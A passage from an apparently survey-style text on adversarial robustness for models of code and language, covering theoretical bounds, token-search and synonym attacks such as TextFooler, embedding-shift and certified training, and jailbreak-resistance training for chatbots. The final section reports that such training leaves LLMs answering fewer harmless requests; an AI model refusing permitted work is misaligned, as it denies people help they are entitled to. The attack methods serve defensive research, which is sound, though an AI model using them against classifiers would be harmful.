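A linear classifier cannot round its inputs. When $\tau$ is proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, it needs at least on the order of $\epsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples to withstand changes of size $\epsilon$, and no linear classifier withstands changes larger than $3\tau$. Schmidt and colleagues also built a form of rounding into neural networks. This greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

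So in this model, robustness to small changes need not reduce accuracy. But rounding doesn't protect against an attacker who replaces whole values. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, each feature matches its class's pattern 60% of the time. The classifier learned from one example adds up one vote per feature, and the correct class wins by 400 votes on average. Each flipped feature reduces this margin by 2, so about 200 flips, or 2% of the features, are enough to change a typical prediction.

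### When an attacker can flip whole bits

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved a limit on robustness to flipped bits. They assume that all strings of $n$ bits are equally likely and that the classifier makes some errors even without an attack. They use the stricter true-label definition of robust error, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier's label for the altered string differs from that string's own correct label.

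The attacker has the hardest task when the misclassified strings are packed closely together, for example when they are the strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean $n/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n}/2$. If the classifier gets the 1% of strings with the fewest ones wrong, these lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. From half of all strings, an attacker can reach them by changing about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ ones to zeros. More generally, for large $n$, raising the error from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ takes at most about

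$$r \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu') - \Phi^{-1}(\mu)\big)$$

flips, where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard normal distribution with a share $\mu$ of the probability below it. With 10,000 bits, 117 flips raise the error from 1% to 50%, and 234 raise it to 99%.

Like Dohmatob's theorem for continuous inputs, this result does not imply a trade-off with accuracy, because the limit loosens as the classifier's clean error falls and disappears when that error is zero. Diochnos and colleagues also note that their assumption does not cover images or other practical data. Programs fit it especially poorly, since very few random strings are valid programs.

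### How many examples robust learning needs

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies how hard it is to learn a classifier that withstands flipped bits. The paper assumes that a fixed rule gives every string its correct label and uses the same definition of error as Diochnos and colleagues. A classifier that follows the rule everywhere therefore has 100% clean and robust accuracy, and the only difficulty is finding it.

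Without any assumption about which strings occur, an attacker who flips a single bit can make robust learning impossible. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every ordinary string, and the label is defined as one of them. A learner can reach perfect clean accuracy without knowing which one, and more examples won't reveal it, because the bits are equal in all of them. Once the attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules give different labels, so any answer is wrong under one of them. Similar redundancy is common in code, where a variable has the same name at its declaration and at every use. But a valid renaming changes all of these together, so it cannot create this mismatch.

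Gourdeau and colleagues then assumed a smoother distribution, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a fixed factor. They studied monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" exactly when every bit in a certain list is 1. They proved that the number of examples needed grows polynomially with $n$ if the attacker can flip at most on the order of $\log n$ bits. If the number of flips grows faster than $\log n$, polynomially many examples are not enough, even when all strings are equally likely.

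The length of the rule explains this threshold. When all strings are equally likely, one string in $2^l$ satisfies a rule that lists $l$ bits. If the list is short, the training set contains enough of these strings for the learner to identify the rule exactly. If it is long, a learner that always answers "no" is almost perfectly accurate, and an attacker with few flips can rarely make a string satisfy the rule. Learning fails when the rule is too long to identify but the attacker has enough flips to satisfy it.

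Diochnos and colleagues had seen this in an experiment with 100 bits and about 7,200 training examples. For rules with 20 or more bits, the training set almost never contained a "yes" example, so the learned classifier was still the initial guess, which answered "yes" only when all 100 bits were 1. Its clean error was below 0.01%, but for a 20-bit rule, about 10 flips on average were enough to make it wrong. It would have seemed far more robust under the original-label definition, because changing its answer took about 50 flips.

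Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the number of flips $\rho$. Roughly, this is because an attacker with $\rho$ flips can satisfy a rule of length $2\rho$ from about half of all strings, but a learner needs about $2^{2\rho}$ examples to see one string that satisfies it. For strings of $n = 10{,}000$ bits, that is $n^2$, or 100 million examples, when $\rho = \log_2 n \approx 13$, and about $10^{60}$ when $\rho = \sqrt{n} = 100$. They also extended the positive result for about $\log n$ flips to decision lists, chains of "if … then … else" rules whose conditions have a bounded length.

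These results apply to learners that receive only random examples. A learner that can ask for the correct label of any string needs $n$ questions to identify a monotone conjunction. It starts with a string of all ones, changes one bit at a time to 0, and notes which changes make the label negative. If a program's label depends only on its behaviour and the permitted edits preserve behaviour, the learner doesn't need to ask for the labels of altered programs, because they are the same as the original's.

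## How are networks hardened when inputs can only change in whole steps?

Adversarial training on images can search for damaging inputs in small steps. A variable name can't change gradually from `array` to `ttypes`, so methods for text and code either search among real replacements, shift the embeddings inside the network, or skip the search.

### Searching among real tokens

A network finds a token's embedding by looking up the token's number in a vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to that number is zero almost everywhere, so it gives an attacker no direction. Yefet and colleagues instead write the token as a one-hot vector $v$, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all others are 0. If $E_k$ is the embedding of token $k$, the network receives $e = \sum_k v_k E_k$, and the gradient is

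$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = E_k \cdot \nabla_e L.$$

One backward pass through the network therefore ranks every possible replacement. Changing token $j$ to token $k$ changes the loss by roughly $(E_k - E_j)\cdot\nabla_e L$, and the attacker picks the token with the largest value. Here is an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings and $\nabla_e L = (-0.5,\ 2)$:

| Name | Embedding | $E_k\cdot\nabla_e L$ | Estimated change in loss |
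|---|---|---|---|
| `array` (current) | (1.0, 0.0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| `list` | (0.8, 0.1) | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| `size` | (0.2, −0.6) | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| `ttypes` | (−0.4, 1.2) | 2.6 | +3.1 |

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings, which is doubtful for a name as distant as `ttypes`. Yefet and colleagues therefore check the estimate by running the network on the renamed program. If the attack fails, they can try other highly ranked names or repeat the step from the new name.

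Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, extended this to eight kinds of edit. Besides renaming variables, parameters and fields, their attacker can add dead code or a print statement, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression, unroll a loop by one step, or wrap the program in a `try` block. An attack with $k$ edits works as follows:

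1. List every sequence of $k$ kinds of edit.
2. Apply each sequence to the program, leaving a hole wherever an edit needs a name or some text. A print statement, for example, leaves a hole for the message.
3. Fill the holes with the tokens that the one-hot gradient ranks highest, using a different token for each hole.
4. Compute the loss on each completed program and keep the program with the highest loss.

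Training then minimises 0.4 times the loss on the original program plus 0.6 times the loss on the altered one. Dividing the search this way saves a lot of computation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, which gives about 3.4 trillion ways to rename the three parameters of a function, but only eight kinds of edit to list when $k = 1$. With $k = 5$ there are 32,768 sequences, so they trained with single edits only. The resulting networks were also more robust to sequences of five. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, where training against short strings of adversarial text also protects a model against much longer ones.

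Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepared all the programs with holes before training began. Edits such as wrapping code in a `try` block change the syntax tree, but the network receives a list of tokens or a sample of paths through the tree. Making the edits during training would therefore require calling an external program-analysis tool and converting its output at every update. The holes are filled during training because the most damaging token depends on the network's current weights.

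Filling the holes is still slow. For an attack on 20,000 test programs, with ten altered versions of each, the researchers needed 10 minutes to make the holes and 120 to fill them. During training they therefore chose new tokens only once every one or two passes through the data. They also used one kind of edit for each batch, whichever had the highest total loss. Each renaming changed one randomly chosen variable. As a result, the network trains on strong attacks, but often not on the worst one for a particular program.

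Like Wang and colleagues, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the worst program is PSPACE-hard in general. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and computer scientists widely believe that some of those problems take more than polynomial time. The proof uses finite automata, which are machines that read a string one letter at a time, change state after each letter, and accept the string if they finish in certain states. Deciding whether $m$ automata all accept some common string is known to be PSPACE-complete.

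This question can be turned into an attack on a program with $m$ variables, each of which stores the current state of one automaton. One kind of edit takes a letter and updates every variable to the state its automaton would enter after reading that letter. Another leaves the program unchanged. The loss is 1 if every variable stores an accepting state, and 0 otherwise. A sequence of edits spells out a string, so the attacker can reach a loss of 1 exactly when the automata accept a common string. If each automaton has at most $n$ states, $n^m$ edits are enough, because a longer string would repeat some combination of states and could be shortened.

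For three automata with ten states each, that is up to 1,000 edits. The proof needs long sequences and specially designed edits, so it doesn't imply that the worst single renaming is hard to find. An attacker could try all 15,000 names for one variable, but trying them all for every program at every update would make training far too slow.

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a fast search for attacks can miss, using sentences short enough to check exhaustively. A film-review classifier trained against gradient-guided typing errors had 74.9% accuracy under the same kind of attack, but only 25.8% when the researchers tried every allowed combination of up to three errors.

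Discrete search can lower clean accuracy by making useful tokens unreliable during training. If the attacker keeps giving `indexOf` methods the variable names typical of `search` methods, the network learns to ignore those names. This may lower accuracy if the network cannot extract the same evidence from the rest of the program, even when it is there.

### Shifting embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the search among tokens by altering the embeddings directly. Let $s$ be the embeddings of all the words in a text, joined into one long vector. The perturbation is a single step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

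$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)}{\lVert \nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)\rVert_2}.$$

The network trains on the sum of the losses at $s$ and at $s + r$. Miyato and colleagues first rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average and spread, because otherwise the network could make them so large that a step of length $\epsilon$ would no longer matter.

The direction of the step matters. Film reviews in their data averaged 239 words, and each embedding had 256 numbers, so $s$ has about 61,000 coordinates. A random step of the same length typically has only about 1/250 of its length along the gradient, so it barely changes the loss. In their experiments, every version of adversarial training gave better accuracy than random noise.

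Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, took several smaller steps instead of one. Starting from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$, their method repeats

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(\theta, s+\delta_t, y)}{\lVert\nabla_\delta L(\theta, s+\delta_t, y)\rVert}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the perturbation back to length $\epsilon$ if it has become longer. This is PGD applied to embeddings. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the backward pass can also supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra expense. Ordinary PGD training discards those gradients until the search is over. FreeLB averages them over all $K$ steps and then updates the weights once, so the network learns from every point along the way.

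A perturbed embedding usually does not correspond to any token, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In the invented example above, a step of length 0.5 along the gradient moves `array` from (1.0, 0.0) to about (0.88, 0.49), where there is no name, and raises the estimated loss by 1.03. Switching to the nearest name, `list`, would raise it by only 0.3. The most damaging name, `ttypes`, is 1.84 away from `array`, well outside the attacker's limit.

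Zhu and colleagues call an attacker on embeddings strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can produce embeddings that no text has. As the example shows, this holds only if $\epsilon$ is large enough to reach the real replacements. Otherwise, the network trains on embeddings that no text has, but not on those of the real replacements. Miyato and colleagues did not present their method as a defence, because they expected an attacker to have no access to the embeddings. They used the perturbations only to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary text, which is also the aim of FreeLB.

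Some later methods stay closer to real tokens. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) allows only perturbations that point towards the embeddings of existing words, although the result can still lie between words. For code, *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) perturbs only identifiers, since altering a keyword such as `return` could correspond to changing what the program does. It also adds the same perturbation to every occurrence of an identifier, because otherwise two uses of one variable would have different embeddings, as if an attacker had renamed only one of them.

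Embedding perturbations are now common in training large language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training a model with 7 billion parameters took 16 hours on eight A100 processors with a method that searches for adversarial tokens, and 6 hours 40 minutes on two with one that perturbs embeddings. The paper's own method rephrases some of the harmful prompts and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, so the perturbed points lie around real attacks. It took four hours on two processors, partly because it used fewer updates. Adding token search for a tenth of the training examples raised its training time on a newer processor from about 2 hours to 16.

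Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why training on embeddings can help against attacks on the input. They proved an upper bound on the error under attack for a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, and this bound falls as the training perturbations grow. But the original inputs in their model are also continuous, so the proof does not cover jumps from one token to another.

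Shifting embeddings can lower clean accuracy if words with different meanings have similar embeddings. In Miyato and colleagues' normally trained network, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" because the two words appear in similar sentences. A large perturbation could move "good" most of the way to "bad" while the label stayed positive. Small perturbations leave such pairs distinct and may mainly stop the network from memorising its training texts.

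### Proving that no substitution works

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can replace every word of a film review with any word from a list of similar ones. The median review then has $10^{31}$ possible versions. Interval bound propagation covers all of them at once by calculating lower and upper limits for every number the network computes.

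The calculation starts by drawing the smallest box around the embeddings of a word and its substitutes, with a separate interval for each coordinate. Suppose a text consists of the single word "film", and the attacker may replace it with "movie" or "picture". The first layer computes $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ from the embedding $(x_1, x_2)$. With invented embeddings, the values are:

| Word | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z$ |
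|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| movie | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| picture | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Interval | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 2.8 |

For a layer with weights $a$ and constant term $b$, the interval for $z$ has centre $\mu$ and half-width $\rho$:

$$\mu = a\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b, \qquad \rho = |a|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2},$$

where $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits of the inputs and $|a|$ contains the weights without their signs. Here $\mu = 2(1.0) - 3(0.4) + 1 = 1.8$ and $\rho = 2(0.2) + 3(0.2) = 1.0$, so $z$ lies between 0.8 and 2.8. If the classifier answers "positive" whenever $z$ is above 0, no substitution can change its answer.

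The largest value any of the three words produces is 2.4. The limit of 2.8 comes from the point (1.2, 0.2), which combines the first coordinate of "picture" with the second coordinate of "film" and belongs to no word. If the classifier switched its answer at 2.5, it would give all three words the same answer, but we could not prove this from the interval. The calculation for the next layer starts from the interval 0.8 to 2.8 and again treats all the inputs as able to reach their extremes independently, so the excess tends to grow with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the bounds became too loose to use on BERT, a much deeper language model than those of Jia and colleagues.

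Training can make the intervals tighter. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{L}(\theta,x,y),$$

where $\overline{L}$ is the upper limit on the loss over all substitutions and $\kappa$ sets its weight. They begin with very small boxes and enlarge them gradually, since using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. They also train an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings before the boxes are drawn, so that similar words fit into smaller boxes. Each pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in standard training. Certifying is quick, however: 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with more than three hours for a search-based attack on the same reviews.

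If the attacker may change only a few symbols, a box for every word covers too much, because it includes texts in which everything has changed. Huang and colleagues therefore use a different shape for the first layer and ordinary intervals from the second layer onwards. Let $s$ represent the original text and $p_1, \dots, p_M$ the texts with a single substitution. For up to $\delta$ substitutions, the first-layer region has corners at $s$ and the points $s + \delta(p_m - s)$. Any text with $\delta$ substitutions is the average of the $\delta$ corresponding corners, so the region contains it. In one set of film reviews, a sentence had at most 206 single-letter changes but more than 1.4 million combinations of up to three. The method covers them all with 207 corners.

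Certified training can reduce clean accuracy even if no real substitution removes useful evidence, because the network must give the right answer throughout regions that consist mostly of impossible inputs and keep its intervals narrow enough for a proof. The certified networks of Jia and colleagues fitted even their training reviews poorly, and making them deeper or wider did not fix this. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

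Another way to obtain a guarantee is to classify many randomly altered copies of an input and take a vote, but the alterations may remove evidence the classifier needs.

### Removing what the attacker controls

Hiding all variable names is the simplest way to make a network completely robust to renaming. Yefet and colleagues replaced every variable with the same "unknown" token, either only at test time or during training as well. Hiding names only at test time requires no retraining, but it gives the network inputs unlike those it learned from. Hiding them during training too lets the network learn to use other evidence.

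Language models can have the same difficulty with unfamiliar names. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested how well they work out the types in a program after its natural names are rewritten. OpenAI's o3 did best but kept only 64% of its original accuracy, even though the types do not depend on those names.

A single placeholder also removes information about what the program does. Both `a - b` and `a - a` become `v - v`, although `a - a` is always zero for ordinary integers. Numbering the variables in order of appearance avoids this, giving `v1 - v2` and `v1 - v1`. But an attacker can then change all the other numbers by adding an unused variable at the start of the program, unless the defence deletes unused variables first.

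Rewriting inputs to a normal form, as Wang and colleagues did for authorship attribution, extends this idea to other edits. The network is then robust to every edit that the conversion undoes, but an attacker can still use any other edit. As with hidden names, the network loses accuracy because the conversion discards evidence.

The method works less well for synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered giving one shared embedding to all words connected by a chain of similar words. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have shared a single embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their attacker can replace each word only once, so it can't follow such a chain, and merging the words would destroy far more information than robustness to this attacker requires.

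Yefet and colleagues also tried hiding only suspicious variable names. Their filter finds the variable whose embedding is farthest from the average of the other names and constants in the program, and replaces its name with the "unknown" token if the distance exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but hides more legitimate names. The filter keeps most of the information in ordinary programs, but it doesn't guarantee robustness, and the researchers assumed that the attacker had no access to it.

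### Adding random edits

Data augmentation uses the same tools for altering inputs but doesn't require a search. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered copies of each review, and up to 64 in some experiments. Ramakrishnan and colleagues added one altered copy of each program. They also tested a method between augmentation and full adversarial training, which picks the kind of edit with the highest loss but fills the holes at random.

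Even 64 copies are a tiny sample of $10^{31}$ versions. Random names are also less challenging for a network than names chosen to fool it. In the earlier example, a variable called `found` usually indicates a method named `search`. An attacker would deliberately put `found` into an `indexOf` method, but augmentation that draws new names at random from a vocabulary of 15,000 will almost never do so. The name remains good evidence, so the network can keep using it while learning to cope with names that carry no information. Augmentation should therefore reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training does, but also leave the network easier to attack.

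*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, does not separate the two methods. It uses "adversarial training" to mean adding automatically disguised malicious programs to the training data, and calls this the main emerging defence against such disguises.

| Method | Guarantee | Training expense | Expected route to an accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
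| Search among tokens | None | High: a new search as the weights change | The network ignores useful tokens that the attacker can replace |
| Shifted embeddings | None for real tokens | Several passes per update, or two with a single step | Perturbations blur words with different meanings |
| Interval bounds | Every allowed substitution, on inputs with a successful proof | Two to four times standard training for small networks | The network must also handle impossible inputs, and fits the data less well |
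| Placeholder names | Every renaming | Close to standard training, or none if applied only at test time | Names disappear, and a single placeholder also hides which variables are the same |
| Normal form | Every edit that the conversion undoes | One conversion per program, then standard training | The conversion discards evidence of style or intent |
| Random augmentation | None | Grows with the number of copies | Useful tokens become slightly less reliable, so the cost should be small |

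## Does hardening cost accuracy in models of natural language?

Training on shifted embeddings usually makes a text classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary text. Training against actual word substitutions is more likely to make it less accurate, and training for certified robustness has reduced accuracy the most. These findings are compatible because the classifiers that gained accuracy remained much easier to attack.

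### Gains from shifted embeddings

Miyato and colleagues tested their method on five collections of text. They also tried a variant, virtual adversarial training, whose penalty works much like the second term of TRADES and can therefore also use unlabelled text. These are the clean accuracies:

| Task | Standard | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.61% | 93.79% | 94.09% |
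| Product reviews (Elec) | 93.76% | 94.39% | 94.46% |
| News topics (RCV1) | 92.60% | 92.88% | 92.95% |
| Wikipedia categories (DBpedia) | 99.10% | 99.21% | 99.24% |
| Short film-review snippets (Rotten Tomatoes) | 82.1% | 83.2% | 80.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on all five. On IMDB, random shifts of the embeddings gave only 92.80%.

Accuracy fell only on Rotten Tomatoes, which had fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and nearly 8 million unlabelled ones. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the penalty on unlabelled text outweighed the labelled examples, so the network learned to favour stable answers over correct ones. A very large $\beta$ in TRADES has the same effect.

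Adversarial training also moved "bad" from third to nineteenth among the nearest neighbours of "good". An image classifier's input pixel values are fixed, but a text classifier learns its own embeddings and can move words with opposite meanings apart. This may be one reason robustness to small shifts conflicts less with accuracy in text than in images.

Zhu and colleagues found similar gains in larger networks already trained on large amounts of text. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, from 88.5 to 88.8. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.44% to 65.36%. There were exceptions, such as BERT-base losing 1.3 points of accuracy on MRPC, a small paraphrase-detection task.

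Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only to shifts in the embeddings. Li, Xu and colleagues (*Searching for an Effective Defender*, 2021) tested FreeLB and ten other defences against attacks that replace words in the text. One attack, TextFooler, replaces influential words with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake (*Is BERT Really Robust?*, 2019). On AG News, a collection of short news items, FreeLB raised BERT's clean accuracy from 94.5% to 94.7% and its accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 31.6%. On IMDB, clean accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.0% and accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 29.4%.

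FreeLB gave some protection, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of inputs, even though it was restricted. It could change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% of those in a film review, and it could query the classifier only a limited number of times. *Subspace Defense* (2024) reports even less protection on other tasks. On QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, a FreeLB-trained model had 90.5% clean accuracy but only 12.8% under the TextFooler attack.

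Li and colleagues improved the protection in FreeLB++ by removing the limit on the length of the perturbation and taking more steps. FreeLB++ reached 95.1% clean accuracy and 51.5% under TextFooler on AG News, and 93.2% and 45.3% on IMDB. Both clean accuracies are above BERT's. The result may not hold for other networks, since *GenFighter* (2024) reports that FreeLB++ performed much worse with RoBERTa on AG News and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences.

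### Losses from training against real substitutions

Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to train networks to withstand every combination of allowed word substitutions. They used IMDB and SNLI, a dataset on which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB and a simpler network on SNLI that adds up word embeddings.

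| Task and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, standard | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, certified | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, standard | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, certified | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Certified training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points on IMDB and 4 on SNLI, but raised accuracy under attack by 67 and 34.5 points respectively. If all errors count equally, the certified IMDB network gets more reviews right overall once attackers alter more than about 11% of them.

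The true robust accuracy of the certified IMDB network lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, an unusually narrow range. The attack shows that the standard network is fragile; its low certified accuracy alone would be weak evidence of that.

Data augmentation with four altered copies of each review raised accuracy under attack on IMDB to only 35.2%, and the bounds certified 0.3% of reviews. On SNLI, augmentation reached 68.5% accuracy under attack, nearly matching certified training. SNLI sentences are short and the attacker could change only the second sentence of each pair, so a few random copies cover much more of the perturbation set.

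Other certified methods have cost less. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace words at random in many copies of a text and combine the classifier's answers. Another method, RanMASK, hides random words instead. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) introduces ASCC, which gives no guarantee but trains on the worst mixture of the embeddings of a word and its substitutes. These mixtures form the smallest convex region that contains all the substitutes, so ASCC covers fewer impossible inputs than a box does. Li and colleagues tested all three on BERT:

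| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Adding adversarial examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

This comparison favours FreeLB++, which needs no list of synonyms. SAFER and ASCC need one, and Li and colleagues gave them a different list from the attacker's. When SAFER and ASCC trained with the attacker's list, their accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose by 14.8 and 10.8 points respectively, while their clean accuracy fell by only 0.5 and 0.9 points.

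The figures for SAFER also depend on how it combines the classifier's answers. The table uses the average of the scores. Switching to a majority vote raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.8% to 78.6% without any change to the underlying classifier. TextFooler uses small changes in the scores to decide which words to replace, and voting hides most of those changes. Li and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare voting defences with others until there are better attacks on voting.

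Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, reduced the expense of searching for real substitutions. Their method, A2T, uses one gradient calculation to rank the words in a text by importance, then replaces them one at a time with synonyms. It runs the search once per pass through the data, until it has adversarial examples equal to 20% of the training set. A second version, A2T-MLM, takes its replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit the gap. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy, averaged over three runs:

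| Task | Training examples | Standard | A2T | A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 20,000 | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 8,500 | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% |
| Yelp business reviews | 30,000 | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% |
| SNLI | 550,000 | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% |

RoBERTa showed the same pattern. A2T raised its accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the three review datasets and lowered it by 0.4 points on SNLI. A2T-MLM lowered it on all four datasets, by up to 3.0 points. Discrete training therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy.

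A2T brought small gains in accuracy but left most inputs open to TextFooler, a stronger attack. On IMDB, hardening BERT cut the success rate of A2T's own attack from 42.9% to 12.7%, but cut TextFooler's only from 85.0% to 66.0%. TextFooler's success rate barely changed on Rotten Tomatoes (91.6% to 90.6%) and rose slightly on Yelp.

### Why some methods gain accuracy and others lose it

Part of the difference comes from the size of the perturbation set. A2T trains on a single altered version of some of the texts, while certified training has to cover every combination of substitutes at once, along with the impossible inputs inside the boxes. Jia and colleagues made the task harder by training against every listed substitute for a word, although the attacker at test time could use only those that a language model scored as plausible in context. Their certified network classified only 86% of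 its training reviews correctly, a lower accuracy than the standard network achieved on unseen reviews.

Perturbation size also matters within a single method. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, FreeLB had 95.5% clean accuracy on AG News and 36.1% under the TextFooler attack. With a limit of 1, which in practice removed the restriction, clean accuracy fell to 94.9% and accuracy under attack rose to 45.8%. Similarly, the clean accuracy of FreeLB++ peaked at five search steps and its robustness at 30. RanMASK lost no clean accuracy on AG News when it hid 5% of the words but lost 2.8 points when it hid 90%, while its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.5% to 37.9%. A network can thus gain clean accuracy from mild perturbations and start to lose it as they grow, while its robustness is still rising.

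The gains probably come from regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples. A network that must give the same answer when an example changes slightly can't rely on accidental details of that example. This should help most when data are scarce, and the results broadly fit. In repeated runs with RoBERTa, FreeLB raised the score on CoLA, a grammar task with 8,500 training sentences, from 67.6 to 71.1. On MNLI, a task like SNLI with 393,000 examples, accuracy rose only from 90.2% to 90.6%. A2T helped on the three small review datasets but not on SNLI. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training raised accuracy on images when the training set was small.

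Extra training text does not explain the gains from A2T. When Yoo and Qi instead trained BERT with a similar number of new examples, made by translating texts into German and back, its accuracy on IMDB stayed at 93.97%, compared with 94.49% with A2T.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from word substitutions that change a sentence's meaning. A language model that fills the gap in "The film was ___" may propose "terrible" as readily as "wonderful". If the altered example keeps its old label, the network learns from a wrong label. Yoo and Qi suggest that this is why A2T-MLM, which takes its substitutes from a language model, produced worse adversarial examples than A2T, which takes its synonyms from embeddings adjusted to keep opposites apart.

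SNLI is especially sensitive to such errors. For example, "A woman is playing a guitar" implies "A woman is playing an instrument", but not if "instrument" is replaced with "violin". The same replacement in a film review would rarely change the reviewer's verdict. This may be why A2T-MLM lost the most accuracy on SNLI and even A2T lost a little there.

Researchers disagree about how often attacks preserve meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not keep their meaning. Human judges in *Is BERT Really Robust?* gave TextFooler's altered sentences an average similarity score of 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI, where 1 means "similar" and 0.5 means "ambiguous".

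One possible reason is that Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual substitutions and then calculated how likely a whole text was to keep its meaning. If each replacement had a 70% chance of keeping the meaning, all ten replacements in a text would do so only 3% of the time, yet a reader might still find the text similar overall. A classifier can be tested fairly as long as the correct label stays the same, even if the exact meaning changes. When the correct label does change, some of the measured lack of robustness is an error in the test, and training on such examples lowers accuracy without making the classifier more reliable.

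### Large language models

Adversarial training for chatbots usually aims to stop the model from giving harmful answers, however the user words the request. The trained model may get more questions wrong, or it may refuse harmless requests, which also lowers accuracy if those refusals count as wrong answers.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, measured both forms before and after training two open models, Meta's Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Continuous adversarial training shifts the embeddings of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The version of MixAT tested here adds reworded requests and a search over tokens. The paper's new method, DAT, applies embedding shifts to a much more varied set of harmful requests written by another language model.

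| Model and training | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Harmful requests that some attack got answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 66.0% | 63.8% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Continuous | 46.4% | 63.7% | 52.0% | 88% |
| MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 51.3% | 77% |
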